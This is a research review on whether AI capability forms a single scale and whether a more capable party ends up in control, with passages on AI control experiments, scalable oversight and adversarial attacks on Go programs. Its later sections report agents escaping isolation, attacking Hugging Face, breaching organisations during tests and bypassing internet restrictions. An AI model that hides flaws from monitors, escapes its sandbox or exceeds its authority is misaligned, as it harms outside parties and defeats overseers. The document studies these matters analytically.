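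Krakauer distinguishes the presence of a common factor in test scores from the claim that a single mental capacity produces it. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that overlap between tests could produce the pattern instead. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 50 of them chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. The first component would be as large as it is in real human data, even though nobody in the example has a general ability. The pattern could also arise if skills help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from her history book.

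The explanation affects what to expect from a better AI system. If one capacity lay behind all the scores, improving it would raise them all, but if the tests merely shared some skills, improving one skill would help only on the tests that used it.

A general factor also describes differences within a population. As *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out, it does not measure how general any one member's abilities are. Nearly all adults can speak a language, so that ability explains little of the variation in their scores, yet it is one of the main things that separate humans from gorillas. The human general factor therefore cannot be the scale behind Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein, however well it summarises human test scores.

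### The evidence from animals

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in other species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the existence of general intelligence a major evolutionary puzzle. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in primates, mice, dogs and some birds. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, puts the factor's share in animals at 30 to 60 per cent, about the same as in humans. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report a general factor in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

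The animal evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier searches for a general factor, in which 6, 8 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. Such studies typically test fewer than 20 animals. The tasks may also be too similar. If an animal solves every puzzle by learning which colour or place brings food, the factor may measure only that kind of learning. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* therefore treats the common factor in dogs as only a statistical construct until researchers can link it to other traits they would expect of general intelligence, such as a tendency to explore.

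Several biologists and psychologists disputed Burkart and colleagues' use of this evidence. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait, so it cannot support conclusions about how minds evolved. In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) raised another concern about ranking species by cognitive ability.

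The concern about ranking species bears most directly on the capability-gap argument. A general factor in mice shows that some mice do better than others at several tasks, but not whether mice rank above or below pigeons. To compare the two species, researchers would have to give them the same tests, and a task that suits a mouse's nose and paws may not suit a pigeon. So even if every species had a strong general factor, those factors might not form a single scale.

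### General factors among AI models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and history. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in humans. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance.

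Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons this is higher than the human figure. Models do not get tired, so they can take very long tests that give precise scores. The tests were also less varied than a full human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63.

Ilić and Gignac had planned to place four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but this produced impossible values. A single factor fitted the scores poorly, so they settled on a general factor with a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Most of the AI models tested were small by current standards. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or *achievement*, meaning how much a model has already learned of what the tests cover.

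Three studies that include newer models found an even stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used 96 configurations of frontier models, each a model under a particular setting, such as how long it may reason, and the first component explained 79 per cent. Krakauer found 90 per cent, with only 19 models and five tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a lower share, about half.

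| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Mostly small models, no spatial tests |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Only standard benchmarks |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% | Some models appear more than once |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Few models and few tests |
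| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% | Estimates fill the gaps in the data |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and different numbers of tests. But in each study, models that scored high on one benchmark usually scored high on others. This is evidence against Mitchell's doubt, at least for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks.

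#### The effect of release dates

Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group of people aged 2 to 20 for a similar reason, since both increase with age. Epoch AI, which found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, warns of this effect in its data. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, but models released within a few months of each other may not.

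Krakauer therefore removed the steady improvement over time and compared each model with what its release date would predict. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. A similar correction by Zhu reduced the first factor from 75 to 60 per cent of the variance that the tests share, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero. In both cases a large common factor remained. The variance removed by these corrections also reflects real differences in ability, since newer models are more capable.

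Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He divided the models by period and compared their scores on four tests:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

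The fall to 64 per cent is weak evidence because it depends on four models. Four test takers can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a growing sample, the first component's share stayed above 90 per cent. He describes his results as provisional. Chance could explain them almost as well as the idea that reasoning models have made abilities more separate.

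#### What one number leaves out

Zhu also tested whether a single number is enough to predict benchmark scores. He left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and similar tasks, the average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. Three factors did slightly better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. So one number captures most of the differences among current models, though there is some evidence of further structure.

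The ADeLe Team, which developed a system for rating what tasks demand, objects that factor analysis can miss important abilities. If all models in a generation have an ability, or none do, it explains no differences among them, so no factor for it will appear. The team also considers it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their ability profile is very uneven.

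Their alternative starts from 18 capabilities chosen in advance, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. They rate how much of each capability a task requires and compare this with a model's record. They used this method to predict which unfamiliar tasks each of 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1, would solve. Given one task that a model solved and one that it failed, the method gave the solved task the higher chance of success in about 73 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the longer list is useful, but not that minds divide into those 18 parts.

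### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at *agentic* tasks, in which a system carries out many steps by itself, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the lowest was OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and connected it with Anthropic's focus on programming agents.

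It distinguishes two possible explanations of the general factor. On the *deep* explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who increase it make their models better at everything. On the *contingent* explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same under either explanation.

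The difference matters to Chalmers's revised argument, in which some capacity G helps to build better AI and also brings gains in another capacity, H. Suppose a company trains a system to write excellent software. If the deep explanation is right, the system may also become better at strategy and persuasion without anyone intending it, whereas if the contingent explanation is right, it will improve at those only if someone trains it to. Companies might well do so, which means that a broadly superhuman system is still possible if abilities are separate, but people would have more opportunity to decide which abilities it has.

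Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's effort on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also points to this explanation, though companies might buy such data because it improves performance far beyond the area it covers.

### Humans and AI on the same axes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score for each AI model. An attempt to place humans on the same index ran into difficulty because most people do almost perfectly on certain visual and abstract puzzles, such as those in ARC-AGI, but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single score cannot show that people are better at one kind of task and these models at the other.

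A model from September 2026 uses four axes instead. It rates each test taker on four abilities and weights those abilities separately for each benchmark. The human test takers are nine groups, from average adults and high-school students to committees of domain experts. The model predicts scores left out for testing much better than a single axis does.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best AI models around 1 September 2026 |
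|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science and advanced mathematics | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | Unknown, since nobody had run the main tests on frontier models |

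AI models have a large lead over human experts on some science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 95 per cent and experts in the relevant field scored 81 per cent. Skilled generalists scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81 per cent and domain experts scored 43 per cent. These tests measure broad recall more than the ability to do research, so they do not show that a model is a better chemist than the experts.

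If the recent trend continues, models will match domain experts on puzzles in spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. These estimates do not include models released since 1 September, which may already have narrowed or closed the human lead.

#### How far to trust the four axes

Only about 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark have a score. The average test taker has six. With so many gaps, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes until its makers added two assumptions:

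- Experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees are at least as good as their members.
- Each new model in a family is likely to be better than the one before it.

The assumptions are reasonable, but they helped shape the four abilities that the analysis found. The assumption about experts also builds a partial ranking of humans into the result. Even with that assumption, four of the ten runs placed some human groups differently, so the exact positions are uncertain. In those four runs, frontier models were still below average adults on puzzles but would soon pass every human group on agentic tasks.

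The model also allows a strong ability to make up for a weak one. A version in which a task requires all the relevant abilities at once did not produce a stable answer. Many real plans are closer to that version, since weakness at one necessary task can ruin them.

The difference between puzzles and science questions is much better supported than the four axes, because it is visible in the raw scores. It refutes a strict single scale, on which a test taker who leads another on one test leads on every test, but it doesn't rule out the weaker idea that some AI systems are better than some people at everything, or that future systems will be better than everyone.

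### Ranking without equal distances

Even if a single axis fit both humans and AI, it would only rank them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 50 to 60. But a pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly isn't 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who answers four correctly.

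The Epoch Capabilities Index seems to solve this problem. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

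The measured size of each improvement depends on the shape of the curve. If α is 1, a model gains one unit of capability by rising from 50 to 73 per cent or from 88 to 95 per cent. If σ were a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times as large as the second. Lewis notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits Epoch AI's data about as well as the S-shaped curve. Switching between the two hardly changes the order of the models, but the distances between them depend on an assumption that the data do not settle. IQ has the same weakness, because the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention.

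The size of an advance in AI can depend heavily on the scale used, as time horizons show. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability increased in proportion to minutes, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. If each doubling counted as an equal step, the upgrade would be about 1.3 steps. Lewis prefers something closer to the second scale, because the time people need also seems to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, but he does not claim that it is the true scale.

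The statement that an AI will be "as far above us as we are above ants" has no measured meaning, because no unit stays the same from ants to humans and from humans to the AI. Lewis allows that people can sometimes compare gaps roughly without such a unit. Most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Similarly, it is reasonable to say that the gap between humans and ants is larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees.

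Someone who uses the ant comparison can also describe what humans would be unable to do, instead of claiming a distance on a scale. Conitzer's stories depend only on the claim that no amount of explanation would let humans assess what the AI is doing. That claim may be false, but people can test parts of it, for example by checking whether experts can learn to judge an AI system's plans.

In a contest, the distance between two players' abilities can have a definite meaning. Some rating systems for games define strength so that a player with twice the strength of another has two-to-one odds of winning. Lewis points out that this works because being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it. Most work has no opponent, so the odds that one person outscores another do not show how much better that person does the job. A struggle for control would have opponents, but nobody could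 repeat it often enough to calculate a rating.

### A test that could decide the question

Lewis thinks that humans and language models each have a common axis of ability because the members of each group are similar to one another, and that the two axes correlate poorly. To check this properly, researchers would have to give the same new tests to frontier models and a broad sample of people, with no missing results. The tests would have to cover abilities that bring power, such as negotiation and long-term planning, as well as exam questions and puzzles.

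A "human level" also depends on which people were tested. Romero and Martínez-Plumed (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, warn that these people often come from a narrow population, and propose expressing every score relative to the whole world's population. To do this with existing data, they use language models to estimate how groups that never took a test would have done, so their scale would need checking against real people from those groups.

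If abilities formed one scale, people and models would rank in the same order on every new test, apart from chance. The results on science and puzzles already make this unlikely for the models of 2026, but it is unknown whether the order will keep changing between tests as models improve. If new models repeatedly beat the best people at unfamiliar kinds of task, including those that bring power, without special training, they would have the superiority that the capability-gap argument assumes, whether or not a single scale exists. If people kept winning at first and lost only after developers had trained models for each new kind of task, that would be evidence for separate abilities.

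Epoch AI suggests a related test, which is to check whether models' scores on an unusual benchmark they have not seen follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders because they do not know what the models saw in training. A developer could avoid this problem by taking two copies of a model, training one further in mathematics alone, and comparing the two on negotiation and planning. If the trained copy improved greatly on those tasks, and the result held for other models and other subjects, that would be strong evidence for the deep explanation.

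## Evidence on whether the more capable party ends up in control

People who defend step 3a, the claim that a far more intelligent party controls a less intelligent one, usually cite a few familiar cases, such as humans and apes or Europeans and Aztecs. In each case, the two sides also differed in other ways, such as weapons, numbers or accumulated knowledge. A case supports step 3a only to the extent that these other differences don't explain the outcome. Games and experiments with AI models allow a cleaner comparison because the two sides differ in far fewer ways, but the stakes are also much lower.

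### Toddlers and apes

Russell's gorilla problem assumes that humans came to dominate other apes because they are more intelligent. To test what that intelligence consists of, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by a similar margin on every kind of task.

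Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food, and six were social. These are some of the average scores:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward as it changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
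| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, which later give them most of their other advantages. But the children also did better on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, so the researchers allow that humans may instead be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

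Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant difference when the animals dealt with their own species rather than with humans. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes overall. Either monkeys and apes are more alike than people expected, or the tests are too crude to detect the differences.

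The study also provides little direct evidence about control, because it tested toddlers, and the humans who control chimpanzees are adults who have spent many years learning from other people.

### Culture and the minds behind it

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that intelligence does not explain why humans have been so much more successful than other apes. In his account, humans get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes do not, because humans inherit tools, number systems and solutions to problems that no individual could have worked out alone. He describes the result as a collective intelligence.

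His evidence includes explorers who got lost in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1854, an American party of 27 experienced frontiersmen set off across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. When their fishhook broke, they could not make another. They ate poisonous plants and a deadly toad, and six of them died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest. The Americans had enough intelligence and motivation, but they lacked knowledge that the Cuna had built up over centuries.

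One reply is that a species needs unusual minds to accumulate culture at all. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) traces human success to reasoning that let our ancestors overcome the defences of plants and animals, for example with traps, weapons and ways of removing poisons from food. Pinker also gives language and cooperation a large role. He doubts that AI systems would want to dominate anyone, but his account of human history supports a link between reasoning and power more strongly than Henrich's does.

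In *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) looked for this reasoning by scanning the brains of people watching videos of tool-making. Areas associated with reasoning about physical objects became more active when someone made a tool or taught viewers how to make it. This suggests that people think about how a tool works even while they learn from others. Bluet and colleagues had predicted that these areas would also respond when viewers saw only the tool at different stages, but they did not. The brain activity also does not show that viewers understood the tool any better.

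Other researchers have asked chains of volunteers to improve a wheel, with each person learning from the one before. Some studies found that progress depended on technical reasoning, while others found that the wheel could improve without anyone understanding it better. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* compares three versions of the experiment and concludes that social learning and causal reasoning are inseparable. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats culture as primary, arguing that advanced human abilities evolved because our ancestors already depended on passing on knowledge.

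These accounts match Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human power took more than clever individuals. A capability gap may therefore take a very long time to produce control if the more capable party has to build its knowledge from nothing. An AI system trained on human writing would not start from nothing, and its copies could share what they learned faster than people can teach each other.

Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the step from chimpanzees to modern humans cannot happen again, because chimpanzees have neither symbolic language nor technology that improves from one generation to the next, and a species can acquire these for the first time only once. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their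 own. Like Deutsch's argument, this concerns what people could understand, but people can understand in general how a far better strategist thinks and still lose to her.

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel has long used computers to design better chips, which then help design the next ones, but its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Much of our machinery already reaches 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so nobody could double its efficiency more than a couple of times. Like the slow experiments in Luuk's model, these limits restrict how quickly a more intelligent party could create new power, but don't prevent it from taking over existing power.

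### Conquest by small forces

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known examples of a small force taking over existing states. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to argue against what he considers a simplistic model of military takeovers, in which an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

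Hernán Cortés began the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521. According to *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons, 13 boats, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Spaniards therefore made up at most about one in eighty of his army. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with only 168 soldiers.

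These cases differ from the one that step 3a describes in an obvious way. Nobody has shown that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Several other things could explain their success:

- **Disease.** Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, but it did far more damage to the Aztecs than to the Spaniards, many of whom had survived it as children.
- **Division.** The city of Tlaxcala and others already wanted to overthrow the Aztecs, and the Incas had just fought a civil war.
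- **Weapons.** The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, and their opponents had little time to learn how to fight cavalry.
- **Experience.** Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands.

Kokotajlo emphasises experience and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. Critics of his essay replied that disease mattered much more. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90 per cent, a tiny force would still have beaten a vastly larger one. But a state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, which would leave it with much less than a tenth of its former strength. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his lesson to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books.

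His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, is harder to explain by disease because he fought around the Indian Ocean, where his opponents had no special vulnerability to European illnesses. However, Afonso captured ports rather than whole empires, and the Portuguese had excellent ships.

Any estimate of how often a small force prevails has to include the failures, which are easier to forget. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four members of his expedition are known to have survived the journey to Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile resisted Spanish rule for centuries.

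The conquests are therefore weak evidence about intelligence, but they show that a party can win control without most of the resources if enough of the other side's people help it. The Tlaxcalans fought alongside the Spaniards and won, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them. An AI system might help some people against others and end up directing both. That would require rivalry between humans, but a modest advantage might be enough.

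### Mothers and infants

Hinton, who thinks less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, has long cited a baby's control over its mother as the exception. Fortune (2025) reports that he told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that intelligent AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He therefore wanted developers to give AI systems something like maternal instincts, with AI as the mother and humans as the baby.

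The more intelligent party does not always get its way. A baby can make an adult get out of bed at three in the morning, although the adult is stronger and far more intelligent. But evolution made mothers responsive over a very long time, because mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. The babies did not design this arrangement, and Hinton acknowledges, according to Entrepreneur, that he does not know how to produce it in an AI system.

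A baby's control is also very limited. She can usually get food and comfort, but her mother decides where they live and has her vaccinated even if she protests. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a baby cannot set goals for her own future, let alone achieve them. Hinton seems to accept this. According to TechCentral.ie, he explained that people can fire an assistant but cannot fire their mother. People therefore could not dismiss a maternal AI, and their safety would depend on its continuing to care about them.

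Critics objected to different parts of the proposal. The TechCentral.ie article calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that she disagreed with Hinton's framing and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. According to illuminem, Hinton thinks forcing a more intelligent system to submit would not work. LeCun, then at Meta, replied that AI systems could have an architecture that limits them to the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. He and Li still hoped for human control, while Hinton had largely given up that hope and hoped instead that AI would be kind.

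### Employers and experts

Adults routinely direct people who know more than they do. A hospital board can dismiss a surgeon whose work none of its members could do, and a homeowner can reject an architect's plans. Bostrom compared the control of AI to principal–agent problems like these. Economists usually assume that the principal, here the board or the homeowner, cannot fully observe the agent's work.

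Suppose a company hires an engineer and can see whether her project succeeds, but not how hard she works. The project succeeds with probability p if she works hard and q if she does not. Working hard costs her the equivalent of c dollars, and the company pays a bonus of b dollars for success. She will work hard only if

pb − c ≥ qb

which means that b must be at least c/(p − q). If the company pays the smallest bonus that works, her expected gain after the cost of her effort is qc/(p − q).

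| Chance of success with effort | Chance without effort | Cost of effort | Smallest bonus | Engineer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | $100 | $250 | $100 |
| 80% | 70% | $100 | $1,000 | $700 |

The engineer gains more when success is weaker evidence that she worked hard, because the company has to pay more to motivate her. Her skill does not cause the gain; if she became more skilled, so that hard work led to success 95 per cent of the time while the chance without effort stayed at 40 per cent, her expected gain would fall from 100 dollars to about 73. In 2019, Hanson used principal–agent research to dispute the idea that smarter agents must create worse problems for the people they serve.

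*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), by the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, measured the cost of relying on an expert. It used nearly 100,000 house sales near Chicago to compare houses that estate agents sold for clients with houses the agents owned themselves. After allowing for differences between the houses, agents left their own on the market about nine and a half days longer and sold them for about 3.7 per cent more. An agent who gets a client another 10,000 dollars may keep only 150 dollars of it, so she has a financial incentive to encourage an early sale.

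Clients lost some money in this way, but they did not lose their houses. They owned the houses, could choose another agent and could go to court if someone cheated them. The agents knew more about the market but were not more intelligent in general, and other estate agents could check their advice.

The engineer's case also assumes that she cannot simply take the bonus. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's review of this research, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), found that its models rarely describe principals much less capable than their agents, and usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. The research therefore shows that less capable people who are protected by institutions can direct experts at a tolerable cost. It cannot show whether those institutions would survive a large capability gap, because it assumes that they work.

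### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides something that history does not, a large number of contests in which both sides start equal. Under the Elo rating system, a player who is D points weaker than her opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Vinding gives 2882 as the highest rating a human has achieved, by Magnus Carlsen, and about 3600 as an estimate for the best possible machine. A gap of roughly 700 points would give Carlsen a score of less than 2 per cent. The best programs now have ratings around that level, although those ratings come mainly from games against other programs and are not exactly comparable with human ones.

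Vinding uses the same numbers to argue that human ability varies more than Yudkowsky's line suggests, because a beginner, rated about 300, is much further from Carlsen than Carlsen is from the best possible machine. But even the smaller gap makes a game with equal pieces hopeless for Carlsen.

Removing some of a chess program's pieces before a game can imitate the head start that humans would have over an AI system. A knight is worth about three pawns, and a rook about five.

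In 2016, grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the chess program Komodo, which gave him a different small advantage in each. He drew three and lost one. In 2020, grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight in every game. Leela Chess Zero's developers have since trained versions of their program specifically to play with missing pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight.

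A material advantage can be enough to defeat a much better planner, but how large it must be depends on the program and on how long the human has to think. An extra knight was more than enough against Komodo in 2020 but is sometimes too little against newer programs. People also make fewer mistakes when they have more time. A grandmaster with an extra queen and several hours should still win almost every time.

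Critics of step 3a can use the chess evidence to argue that no amount of skill makes up for every disadvantage. Its defenders can reply that the head start humans need has grown as chess programs have improved. They can add that an AI system, unlike a chess program, might persuade people to give up their advantage, for example by giving it access to their computers.

### The amateur who beat a Go program

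A weaker player can also win from an equal position if the stronger one has a flaw. In early 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals, without using a computer during the games. He exploited the program's poor evaluation of groups of stones that form a ring, surrounding a large group before KataGo responded to the threat.

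Pelrine's team had found this weakness by training another program to look for one. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), reports that this program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. The weakness also affected other top Go programs.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three later attempts to repair the weakness in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had trained it on positions that exploited the weakness. Tseng's team trained a second program repeatedly against newly found attacks and built a third with a different kind of neural network. The repairs helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games against the three programs.

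This is the clearest evidence that a system can be highly skilled in a domain and still be beaten. But the attackers had advantages that people may not have against a superintelligent AI. They could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not learn from its losses. Pelrine could also have lost every game without harming anyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people would have only one chance.

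AI developers have the first of these advantages. They can copy their own models and test them thousands of times before release, which gorillas could not do with early humans. The failed repairs are less encouraging. A lasting weakness can help people defeat a system, but if developers cannot reliably train a known weakness out of a Go program, they may also struggle to train dangerous behaviour out of a much more general system.

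### Weaker supervisors and stronger models

Researchers have begun to study oversight directly by letting a weaker AI model, or a person with less information, supervise a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, mistakes included. They measured how much of the strong model's advantage survived:

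share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's best possible score − supervisor's score)

If a supervisor scores 60 per cent and its student scores 81, but the student would have scored 90 after training on correct answers, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points in the gap, or 70 per cent. The students usually did better than their supervisors. With an improved training method, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which answers people would prefer. No student was trying to mislead its supervisor, so the experiments did not test the situation that worries Cotra.

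Another approach is to have two strong models argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found that debate helped most when the judge lacked information, and helped less consistently when the judge could see everything and was only less capable.

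Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumed in *AI Control* (2023) that the stronger of two models was hostile. They asked GPT-4 to write programs and sometimes hide a flaw in them, then used a weaker model and a small amount of human checking to look for the flaws. Their best methods caught most of the flaws and kept most of the benefit of using GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 could not easily tell when someone would check its work.

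How this changes with the gap matters most for step 3a. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated it in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, with ratings like those in chess. They calculated that oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 9 to 14 per cent in three others, which involved social deception, hidden flaws in code and a simulated conflict. These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, each supervising one a little stronger than itself.

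Together, the experiments suggest that supervisors can oversee models somewhat more capable than themselves, especially with good tools and some human checks, and that this gets harder as the gap widens. But nearly all of the experiments use short tasks with known answers, and nobody has tested supervision across a gap as large as the one in the capability-gap argument.

### AI agents outside their authority in 2026

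On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July during an evaluation of their hacking skills (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

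METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. They apparently sought access as a means to an end, so they were unsafe even though they do not seem to have wanted power over anyone.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

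Each company then restricted its own work:

| Company | What it paused or delayed |
|---|---|
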